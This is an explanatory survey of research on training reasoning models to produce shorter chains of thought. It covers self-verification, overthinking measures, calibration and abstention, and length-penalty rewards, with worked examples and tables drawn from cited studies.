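# Training reasoning models to think less: what happens to self-checking and to confidence in wrong answers

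## What is self-verification in a reasoning model?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before giving a final answer. Developers start with an ordinary language model, which produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and train it further on problems whose answers a computer can check. Self-verification is the part of this working where the model tests a result it has already reached. It might substitute a solution back into an equation or redo a sum a different way. If the test fails, the model may try again.

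All of this takes tokens, which take time and money to generate. Much of the reasoning is redundant, a problem known as overthinking, so developers also train models with a length penalty, a term in the training reward that lowers the score of longer outputs. A model trained this way might drop its checks along with the redundant text, and more of its mistakes might then reach the user with nothing to mark them as doubtful.

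### The reasoning trace

The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for shortening traces, treats the trace as a series of reasoning units followed by an answer. Some units contain words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often signal a change of direction.

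*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) divides the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, into a problem definition, a first attempt at a solution, one or more cycles of reconsidering, and a final decision. The problem definition and final decision stay about the same length across tasks. Most of the variation in length comes from the cycles of reconsidering, so a training method that shortens traces probably has the most to cut there.

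### How rewards for right answers produce long traces

Models can learn to write long reasoning traces without being rewarded for length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. R1-Zero was rewarded for a correct final answer, which a program could confirm by comparing numbers or running code against tests, and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on how long the reasoning was or whether it included checking.

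R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and its responses grew steadily longer. The researchers also counted "reflective" words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. These counts are a crude measure of self-verification, because the list includes "but" and "however", and longer responses contain more of most words. The researchers also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, which may account for part of the spike.

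The algorithm behind this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model samples a group of $G$ answers, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes an advantage, which measures how much better or worse that answer did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

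DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a group with 4 correct answers has a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. With 12 correct answers, the advantages are about +0.58 and −1.73, so a correct answer counts for more on a question the model usually fails. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, their rewards are identical and the model has nothing to learn from the group. For that reason, the training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one wrong answer.

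Training then raises the probability of tokens in answers with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens in those with negative advantages. When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in an answer has the same advantage. A check that fixed the solution therefore gets the same advantage as a pointless third re-addition in the same correct answer. Any other term in the reward, such as one for length, also affects the advantage through the comparison within the group.

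### Where the checking comes from

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already turns up in some of the model's attempts. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, showed this with two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both in the same way on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target (25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4). Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. The researchers traced the gap to four behaviours that Qwen showed from the start and Llama mostly lacked:

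- Verification: systematic checking of intermediate results.
- Backtracking: dropping an approach once an error shows up.
- Subgoal setting: breaking the problem into manageable steps.
- Backward chaining: working from the desired result towards the inputs, as when a player with a 4 and a target of 32 looks for a way to make 8.

After Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviours, the same reinforcement learning brought it up to Qwen's level, even when the solutions in the examples were wrong. Examples of equal length filled with placeholder tokens did not help, and Llama stayed at roughly 30–35%. So the content of the extra text mattered, at least for a small model on one kind of puzzle. In runs that began with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

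Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks in words, noting for instance that a product was too high. Later it tried one combination after another until one worked, without writing any evaluation in between. A model that writes fewer checks may therefore still be testing its results.

### Rechecking and rethinking

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides reflective steps into rechecks and rethinks. A recheck tests a result the model has already written, without bringing in a new strategy. This is self-verification in the sense used so far. A rethink changes the approach, for instance by revising an assumption or abandoning a plan. A recheck is corrective if it finds an error and leads the model to fix it, and confirmatory if it leaves the result unchanged. Long and colleagues found far more confirmatory rechecks than corrective ones.

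An invented trace shows how these fit together. The model is asked for the longer side of a rectangle with a perimeter of 34 and an area of 60.

| Step | Text of the trace | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First find what the two sides add up to. Half of 34 is 17. | Subgoal setting |
| 2 | Try pairs: 10 × 7 = 70, 11 × 6 = 66. The sides may not be whole numbers, so drop this and use a quadratic. | Rethinking, with backtracking |
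| 3 | x² − 17x + 60 = 0. The discriminant is 289 − 240 = 59. | A slip: the difference is 49 |
| 4 | So x = (17 + √59) / 2, about 12.34. | A wrong candidate answer |
| 5 | Check: the other side is 4.66, and 12.34 × 4.66 is about 57.5, not 60. | Self-verification, which fails |
| 6 | Back to the discriminant: 289 − 240 = 49, so x = (17 + 7) / 2 = 12. | Backtracking and repair |
| 7 | 12 × 5 = 60 and 12 + 5 = 17. Good. | Confirmatory recheck |
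| 8 | Let me make sure: 5 × 12 = 60. Yes. The answer is 12. | Another confirmatory recheck, then the final answer |

A candidate answer is an answer the model states in the trace before giving its final one. This trace has two, 12.34 and 12. Backtracking means abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point. It can come with a change of method, as in step 2, or follow a failed check, as in step 6.

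Not all researchers define these terms the same way. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) labels only the check itself as verification, and labels a step as backtracking only if it contains both a statement that something failed and a switch to something else. Step 6 would probably count as backtracking under this definition. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) labels a step as backtracking only if it switches from one plan to another, and has a different label for a statement that corrects an earlier one. Under this scheme, step 2 is backtracking and step 6 is a correction. Counts of backtracking can differ between papers just because the definitions differ.

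Lee and colleagues also distinguish checks by when they happen. Global verification starts after the model has a first full answer, as in step 5, while local verification catches a problem midway. In one chemistry example, the model computes the mass of a group of atoms as 16 + 13, stops, and replaces it with 16 + 29. Across 1,260 traces in mathematics, science and argumentation, they counted 19.1 local checks per trace and 6.1 global ones. Where a local check led to an explicit correction, 64% of the original steps were valid, compared with 84% of the replacements. Language models did most of the labelling, with a sample corrected by hand, so the exact figures may be somewhat off. Still, a study that looks only at what happens after the first answer will miss most of the checking.

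Not every error needs to be corrected, either. In the same data, about 80% of the erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had already abandoned that line of reasoning. Only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. Researchers disagree about how much reflection helps overall. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies that credit reflection with preventing reasoning from collapsing and others that find it mostly superficial.

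### Confidence, calibration and abstention

Checking can change a model's answer or how sure the model should be of it. Researchers often measure a model's confidence by asking it to state a percentage next to its answer. The model is calibrated if those percentages match how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which 80 of 100 predictions made with 0.8 confidence should be correct.

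The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a stated confidence of 90% and 40 with a stated confidence of 60%. It gets 45 of the first group right (75%) and 22 of the second (55%), so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the questions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, where 0 is perfect.

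A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model in this example got 67 answers right in all, so if it had stated 67% on every question, its ECE would be zero. For this reason, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In practice, the three small reasoning models they sampled gave confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence clustered at a few high values on wrong answers too. Larger models may do better. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the average correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right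 was 0.94 for five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

Abstention goes further than low confidence because the model declines to answer, says that information is missing, or asks for clarification. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around unanswerable questions, does not count a response as abstention if it answers the question as written without enough of a caveat. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) uses a broader definition that includes refusals to give harmful help, which have little to do with whether a model checked its work.

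Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "I don't know" never scores higher than a guess. They propose telling the model to answer only above some confidence $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. At $t = 0.9$ the deduction is 9 points, so guessing raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

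In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how rewarding only correctness affects a model's stated confidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on factual questions, some with the supporting paragraphs removed. It answered 63% of the test questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. We would expect these scores from a model that claimed to be certain of every answer.

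A wrong answer does less damage when the model expresses doubt about it, because the user has a reason to check it. Two models might each get 80 of 100 questions right, with one stating 95% confidence in every answer and the other stating 95% on its correct answers and 40% on its errors. A user who double-checks every answer below 50% will review all 20 of the second model's errors and none of the first's. Training can move a model towards the second pattern. After the calibration training in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of the model's remaining errors were low-confidence, with no loss of reasoning accuracy.

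### Four separate questions

Suppose training shortens the rectangle trace. If the model skips step 8, it still answers 12, and the user gets the answer sooner. If it stops after step 4, it answers 12.34 instead. Both traces are shorter, so we can't tell from length alone whether thinking less does harm.

Training a model to think less raises four separate questions about self-checking. The first is whether the training removes checks. Written checks are easy to count, but Qwen's behaviour on Countdown suggests that the count can miss some of the checking. The second is whether any lost checks were useful, meaning that they would have caught an error that mattered. The third is whether accuracy falls. It may not, if the lost checks only confirmed earlier work or the model now makes fewer mistakes to begin with. The fourth is whether the remaining errors are stated more confidently than before.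 Accuracy doesn't measure this, since a model can get as many questions right as it used to while no longer indicating which answers are uncertain.

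## How much of a long reasoning trace is wasted?

In the rectangle example, the final recheck clearly adds nothing. To measure waste across thousands of traces, researchers need a rule for deciding which tokens were unnecessary, and their estimates depend heavily on that rule.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) made one of the first attempts to measure this waste in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They asked several models what 2 plus 3 is. Models built in the style of o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, used on average about 20 times as many tokens as conventional models (1,953% more) to reach the same answer. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote 13 solutions, which included counting objects, subtracting to check the sum, and converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. The first solution took 39 of the response's 901 tokens.

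Chen and colleagues measured this as outcome efficiency, the number of tokens a model needs to first reach the correct answer divided by the total number of tokens in its response. A response that never reaches the correct answer scores 0, and a model's outcome efficiency is its average score over all the questions. The response to "2 plus 3" scores 39/901, or 4.3%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 52.3% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.0%. Both models scored lower on elementary-school word problems. They also wrote more solutions to the easy MATH500 problems than to the hard ones.

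The later solutions rarely seemed to be needed. Among responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time, but this figure excludes responses that never reached a correct answer. The efficiency measure also counts all tokens after the first correct answer as waste, although the model has no answer key to confirm that the answer is right. A model that always checks once will lose points on every question it got right the first time, even if checking corrects its mistakes on other questions.

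### Stopping a trace at every step

In the more recent *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how the extra tokens affect accuracy. They cut complete traces off about every 256 tokens and, at each cutoff, made the model answer 16 times without further thinking. The fraction of correct answers shows how accurate the model is with only the reasoning up to that point.

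Let $L(k)$ be the number of tokens in the first $k$ steps of a trace with $n$ steps, and $P(k)$ the fraction of correct answers after step $k$. The reference point $k^*$ is the earliest one at which $P(k)$ reaches its highest value. Guan and colleagues then define an overthinking ratio (OR) and an accuracy degradation (AD):

$$\text{OR} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}, \qquad \text{AD} = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

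Suppose a trace runs to 10,000 tokens. The model's accuracy peaks after 4,000 tokens, with 12 of 16 answers right, and falls to 10 of 16 by the end. The overthinking ratio is 60% and the accuracy degradation is 12.5 percentage points.

Guan and colleagues applied this to six open models and 963 questions, with 16 traces per question. On average, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after the reference point, and accuracy was 9.03 points lower at the end of the trace than at the reference point. The table gives averages over the six models.

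| Questions | Accuracy with no thinking | Accuracy with full thinking | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 |
| MATH500 (easier mathematics) | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 |

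Thinking roughly doubles average accuracy, but it goes on too long. Late in a trace, most steps leave accuracy unchanged, and of the steps that do change it, a larger share lower it than earlier in the trace.

I would treat 64.3% as an upper estimate, because it includes questions the model never gets right, where it had good reason to keep trying. If all 16 answers are wrong at every point in a trace, the model's highest accuracy is zero. It first reaches that before it starts thinking, so the whole trace counts as overthinking.

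Luck also inflates both measures. In an extreme case, if a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 20 stopping points, more thinking would neither help nor hurt. But with 16 answers per point, the best of the 20 would show an accuracy of about 73% by chance, and the accuracy degradation would be around 23 points. Guan and colleagues tested for this by using fewer of their samples. With 4 answers per point, the overthinking ratio rose to 74.7% and the accuracy degradation to 11.1 points. With more than 16 answers per point, both would probably fall below the published figures.

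Even a perfect measure of waste wouldn't determine when a model should stop. The overthinking ratios of two traces by the same model on the same question differed by 20 points on average. Guan and colleagues calculated that the models could match their full accuracy with 14.2% of the token budget if someone with the answer key chose the best stopping point for each trace. If that person instead set one token limit for all traces on a question, the models would need 35.0%. The practical stopping methods the researchers tested did worse than these ideal versions.

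### What models do after their first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied everything after the first candidate answer, which seems the easiest part of the trace to cut. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to mark every line that stated a candidate answer, and human reviewers judged about 94% of a sample of these marks correct.

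Kang and colleagues define a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. As with rechecks, a reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong, and corrective if the answer changes from wrong to right. The remaining reflections change a right answer to a wrong one or replace one wrong answer with another.

More than 90% of reflections confirmed the model's earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflections used 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised final accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points over that of the first answer.

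Qwen3-8B also stated more candidate answers per trace on easier problems, with an average of 6.9 on MATH500 and 3.7 on the much harder AIME 2025. This matches what Chen and colleagues saw in earlier models.

Confirmatory reflections include cases where a model rechecks a wrong answer and approves it. These can be harmful, because a user who reads the trace may then trust the wrong answer more.

The study also leaves out checks before the first answer, which made up most of the checking in Lee and colleagues' traces, so it doesn't measure how much of a model's checking is redundant overall.

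### Are rare corrections worth having?

Most first answers are right, and a check can only correct a wrong one. So even if fewer than 2% of reflections fix anything, that doesn't show that a model could drop them and lose almost nothing.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its first answer is correct on 70 of them. It then reflects four times on each question, and its final answer is correct on 73. Three corrective reflections out of 400, or 0.75%, would be enough to produce this gain. But reflection also reduced the number of wrong answers from 30 to 27, which is a tenth of the model's errors. Whether that justifies the extra tokens depends on how serious a mistake would be.

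We can do the same calculation with Kang and colleagues' results, averaged over the five benchmarks. The last column is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Net share of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
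| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |

These are net figures. The number of errors repaired must be somewhat higher, because some reflections turned right answers into wrong ones.

Reflection fixes a much larger share of first-answer errors on easy problems than on hard ones, a difference the averages don't show. MATH500 had the most reflections of any benchmark, and they also fixed the largest share of errors there, between 29% and 67% depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1-0528's accuracy rose from 95.2% to 98.4%, which cut its errors by two thirds. On AIME 2024, no model fixed more than 9% of its errors, and one became slightly less accurate. My guess is that many errors on easy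 problems are slips that a second look can catch, while on hard problems the model often lacks the idea it needs.

The MATH500 figures may be too high. If the language model that marked candidate answers sometimes mistook an intermediate result for an answer, the trace would appear to contain an error followed by a repair. Real errors are so rare on MATH500 that a handful of these mistakes would noticeably raise the figures.

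However, Kang and colleagues also ran an experiment that supports the same conclusion. They trained a small model to spot candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them, and made Qwen3-8B stop thinking at the first one. This saved 29.9% of tokens but led to about a quarter more errors, as average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, close to the accuracy of its first answers. On MATH500, it used half as many tokens, but its error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%.

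They then added a second small model that used only the question to predict whether reflection would help. If so, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate answer. This version saved 24.5% of tokens and lost 2.9 points. When they changed the settings to save more tokens, the loss grew faster than the savings, from 1 point at 12.0% of tokens saved to 8.1 points at 40.7%.

### Rechecks as training material

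Rechecks might also matter because models learn from traces that contain them. Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two ordinary language models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on traces with different amounts of reflection.

They started with traces that reached the correct answer and stated it more than six times. They cut each one at its first, second, third, fourth, fifth or sixth candidate answer, then had the model that wrote the trace write a final response. This gave six datasets, named "cut-at-1" to "cut-at-6". Each had 28 million tokens, so the datasets with longer traces covered fewer questions. Cut-at-1 had 6,754 questions and cut-at-6 had 3,405.

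The models trained on more reflection did better, even though they saw half as many questions. With traces written by Qwen3-8B, cut-at-6 beat cut-at-1 by an average of 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. The models also wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace, which contributed the other 0.3. With traces written by DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which reflection contributed 1.15.

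Kang and colleagues suggest that a model learns from traces with many rechecks because they show several ways of solving the same problem. If they are right, removing rechecks from training data could make a model's first answers worse, and counting corrections would not reveal this risk.

The traces in this experiment were chosen for repeating a correct answer, so it isn't surprising that the models didn't learn to fix mistakes. The researchers therefore ran another experiment, varying the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%. The share made no clear difference for these small models, at least with this many examples. After a wrong candidate answer, the next one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time.

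Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues found that it improved first answers by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one, but increased the contribution of reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This training rewarded correct answers, and a reward for brevity might affect reflection differently.

### Early repairs and late bursts

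If some rechecks are valuable and most are not, their timing might help tell them apart. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied backtracking in 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. They had the same model score each line for how strongly it reversed earlier reasoning. They then grouped strong reversals into bursts, in which each reversal begins within 500 words of the one before.

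At a moderate threshold, at least 93% of correct traces and nearly 100% of wrong ones contained backtracking. It also began sooner in correct traces. On AIME 2024, backtracking typically began about 2,000 words into a correct trace and 3,000 words into a wrong one.

The differences were larger near the end of the traces. On AIME 2024, 21–25% of the lines in the last twentieth of wrong traces were reversals, compared with 4–5% in correct traces. On AIME 2025, the figures were 13–15% and about 3%. Wrong traces also averaged between four and five bursts of two or more reversals, while correct ones averaged about two. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that an early, isolated repair is often part of successful reasoning, and that repeated late reversals suggest the model is stuck.

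Late backtracking may accompany wrong answers without causing them. A model that can't solve a problem will keep backtracking, so harder problems will produce both more reversals and more errors. Stopping the model before its last burst of backtracking would shorten the trace, but the problem would often still be unsolved.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, also interpret changes of direction as a symptom. They examined more than a million traces from small Qwen and Llama models, and used GPT-4o to identify places where a model abandoned one strategy for another. Under this strict definition, only about 6.3% of traces contained a shift, and those traces were usually less accurate than the rest.

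But reconsidering could still help when the researchers chose the moment. They measured each model's uncertainty by its entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. When entropy was high, they prompted the model to reconsider and work through the problem again. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.41 points, with smaller gains on crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. The models' own changes of strategy weren't reliably helpful, even at high entropy. It seems these models could benefit from reconsidering but were poor at deciding when to do it.

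### Reasoning past the right answer

Extra reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of overthinking. In both, the model keeps reasoning after it could have answered correctly. The overthinking is verbose if the final answer is still correct and harmful if it is wrong.

To measure this, they cut each trace at every line break and forced one answer per cut. Guan and colleagues used a similar method but forced more than one answer per cut. They then compared the model's actual accuracy with the accuracy it would have had if it had stopped at the first correct answer. Most of their tests used models that reason about images, but they also tested two models on text alone.

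| Model and benchmark | Actual accuracy | Accuracy if stopped at first correct answer | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 on GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1 on GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3 on AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1 on AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

On these figures, Qwen3 got a third of the AIME questions wrong after reaching a point where it could have answered them correctly. Stopping at the right time would then be far more valuable than any amount of checking.

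I think these figures overstate the waste, because a single lucky guess counts as having reached the answer. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random at each of 10 cuts would pick the right one at least once 94% of the time, and Qwen3's traces on GPQA had about 125 cuts. Real guesses from neighbouring cuts will be much more alike than independent random guesses, so the overstatement is smaller in practice.

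Caldarella and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that lucky guesses explain their results. In their image tests, harmful overthinking occurred on 11% of solved multiple-choice questions and 24% of solved free-form questions. If guessing were the explanation, the multiple-choice rate should be higher, because those answers are easier to guess. AIME answers are also hard to guess, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its percentages are based on very few questions.

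The results also seem to conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, who found that all eight of their models improved, on average, after their first answer. This is probably because the two studies define an answer differently. Kang and colleagues waited until the model wrote one down, while Caldarella and colleagues made it give one at every line. A model may lean towards the right answer early on, for poor reasons, and move away from it before writing any answer down. Once it has reasoned its way to a correct answer, it is much less likely to abandon it.

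In the image tests, Caldarella and colleagues stopped the models once their forced answer had stayed the same for five steps. This halved the average trace length, but the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. A stable answer may be a wrong one that the model hasn't yet reconsidered.

They also used a language model to classify what went wrong between the last correct point and the end of each trace. The models misread the image or drew a conclusion that didn't follow from their own reasoning more often than they made arithmetic mistakes, which were never the most common cause.

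### First guesses that set off rechecking

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that a model can keep checking an answer it has already worked out correctly because that answer conflicts with a quick guess it formed on reading the question. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 has to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Its quick guess is 2, and after correctly counting 3, it keeps rechecking the result.

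Researchers got a model's quick guesses by having it answer each question 64 times without reasoning. They then split the questions in half by how far these guesses were from the model's reasoned answer. Across three models and three tasks, traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap.

Dang and colleagues found that, within a task, the models took about as long to reach their first answer whether the gap was large or small. Most of the extra length came afterwards. They argue that this is evidence against the possibility that harder questions produce both bad guesses and long traces.

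In one of two interventions on a 14-billion-parameter model, they deleted the question from the input as soon as the model produced its first answer, leaving it with only its own reasoning. This cut the number of tokens generated after that point by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter-counting but rose on the harder tasks, and the model solved three more of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. However, deleting the question also leaves the model with less to check its answer against, so it might stop sooner even if its first answer had no influence.

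The other intervention changed the guess directly. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on statements that gave wrong answers to letter-counting questions it had previously guessed well. Its traces on those questions averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 for a model trained on wrong statements about other questions. Training on correct statements about questions it had guessed badly shortened the traces, which averaged 412 tokens compared with 601. This is better evidence that the guess affects the amount of checking, though only for one model and a very simple task.

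When a model's quick guess and its reasoned answer disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so checking further is sensible in principle. But on problems as hard as those in AIME 2024, a mismatch is very weak evidence that the reasoning went wrong, because the two answers will nearly always differ. The three models' guesses on that test were right at most 3.3% of the time, while their reasoned answers were right 63% to 77% of the time.

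Shorter training examples didn't remove the influence of the guess. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on short solutions of the kind Chen and colleagues had proposed. Its traces on AIME 2024 became shorter, but those with a large gap were still 35% longer than the others. Its accuracy also fell from 63.3% to 50.0%, a difference of four problems out of 30.

### Why shorter samples are more often right

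The evidence so far suggests that long traces contain a lot of waste and that some of the reasoning in them is harmful. When a model answers the same question many times, its shorter attempts also tend to be the correct ones, which is a simpler argument for brevity.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) showed this with four reasoning models by generating 20 responses to each question and comparing the shortest, the longest and a random one. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

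| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The shortest traces were up to 34.5 points more accurate than the longest and in most cases used less than half as many tokens. The comparison excluded traces that hit the length limit before finishing. Including them would probably have made the longest traces look even worse. On GPQA, the shortest traces had a smaller advantage over random ones, and for R1-670B they had none.

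The advantage of short traces appears when we compare attempts at the same question. Hard questions may still need more thought than easy ones. When Hassid and colleagues sorted the mathematics questions by difficulty, the models used two to three times as many tokens on the hardest third as on the easiest.

Nor does it show that making a model write less will make it more accurate. The model was not told to keep these traces short, and they may be short because it chose a good approach, which let it finish quickly and made a right answer likely. A bad approach leads to contradictions and backtracking, which lengthen the trace, and the answer is more likely to be wrong. Hassid and colleagues found this pattern of backtracking in R1-32B, whose correct traces contained an average of 95 words such as "wait", compared with 352 in incorrect ones.

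Short attempts can be more accurate than long ones even when cutting the long ones short would lower overall accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model finds a good approach to a problem in half of its attempts. Those attempts take 3,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other half take 10,000 tokens and are right 40% of the time, because the model sometimes recovers. Overall accuracy is 65%. If every attempt had to end at 3,000 tokens, the good attempts would be unaffected, but the others would not have time to recover, and perhaps 10% of them would be right. Overall accuracy would fall to 50%.

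A safe way to use the correlation is to choose among attempts without changing how the model reasons. Hassid and colleagues ran several attempts in parallel, stopped them all once the first few had finished, and took a majority vote among the finished ones. Stopping after the first three gave better accuracy than a vote among all the attempts for the same number of tokens, and took up to 33% less time.

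Researchers have to change the model to find out whether brevity itself helps. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, each on 1,000 traces, using the shortest of 10 attempts at each question, the longest, or a random one. The model trained on the shortest traces scored 57.9% on the mathematics benchmarks, slightly higher than the 56.3% for random traces and 56.0% for the longest. It used only 5.8% fewer thinking tokens than the model trained on random traces.

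In Kang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the models trained on the shortest traces did worst. The two results are compatible because the traces were short for different reasons. Hassid and colleagues chose attempts in which the model had needed less reasoning, including rechecking, while Kang and colleagues took long attempts and cut off the rechecks. A length penalty could lead a model either to find more direct solutions or to skip the final check, since it rewards both equally.

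## How does reinforcement learning shorten reasoning?

Training a model to write less works much like the training that made its reasoning traces long, except that the reward depends on length as well as correctness. The designer has to decide how to score a wrong answer, how much to penalize a correct answer for being long, and what happens if the model reaches a token limit before answering.

### A fixed price per token

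The simplest design charges a correct answer a fixed amount for every token. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write it as

$$R(o_i) = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma |o_i| & \text{if } o_i \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $o_i$ is one of the model's answers, $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens and $\gamma$ is the price per token. With a price of 0.00005, for example, a correct answer scores 0.9 at 2,000 tokens and 0.6 at 8,000. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, and so does one that reaches the limit before stating a result. At this price, a correct answer of more than 20,000 tokens would score below zero, which is worse than being wrong.

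Peng and colleagues trained two small models with this reward. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview is the same model after further reinforcement learning. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the distilled model used 28% fewer tokens after training with the reward, and its accuracy barely changed, from 65.0% to 64.6%. DeepScaleR used 34% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 68.3%.

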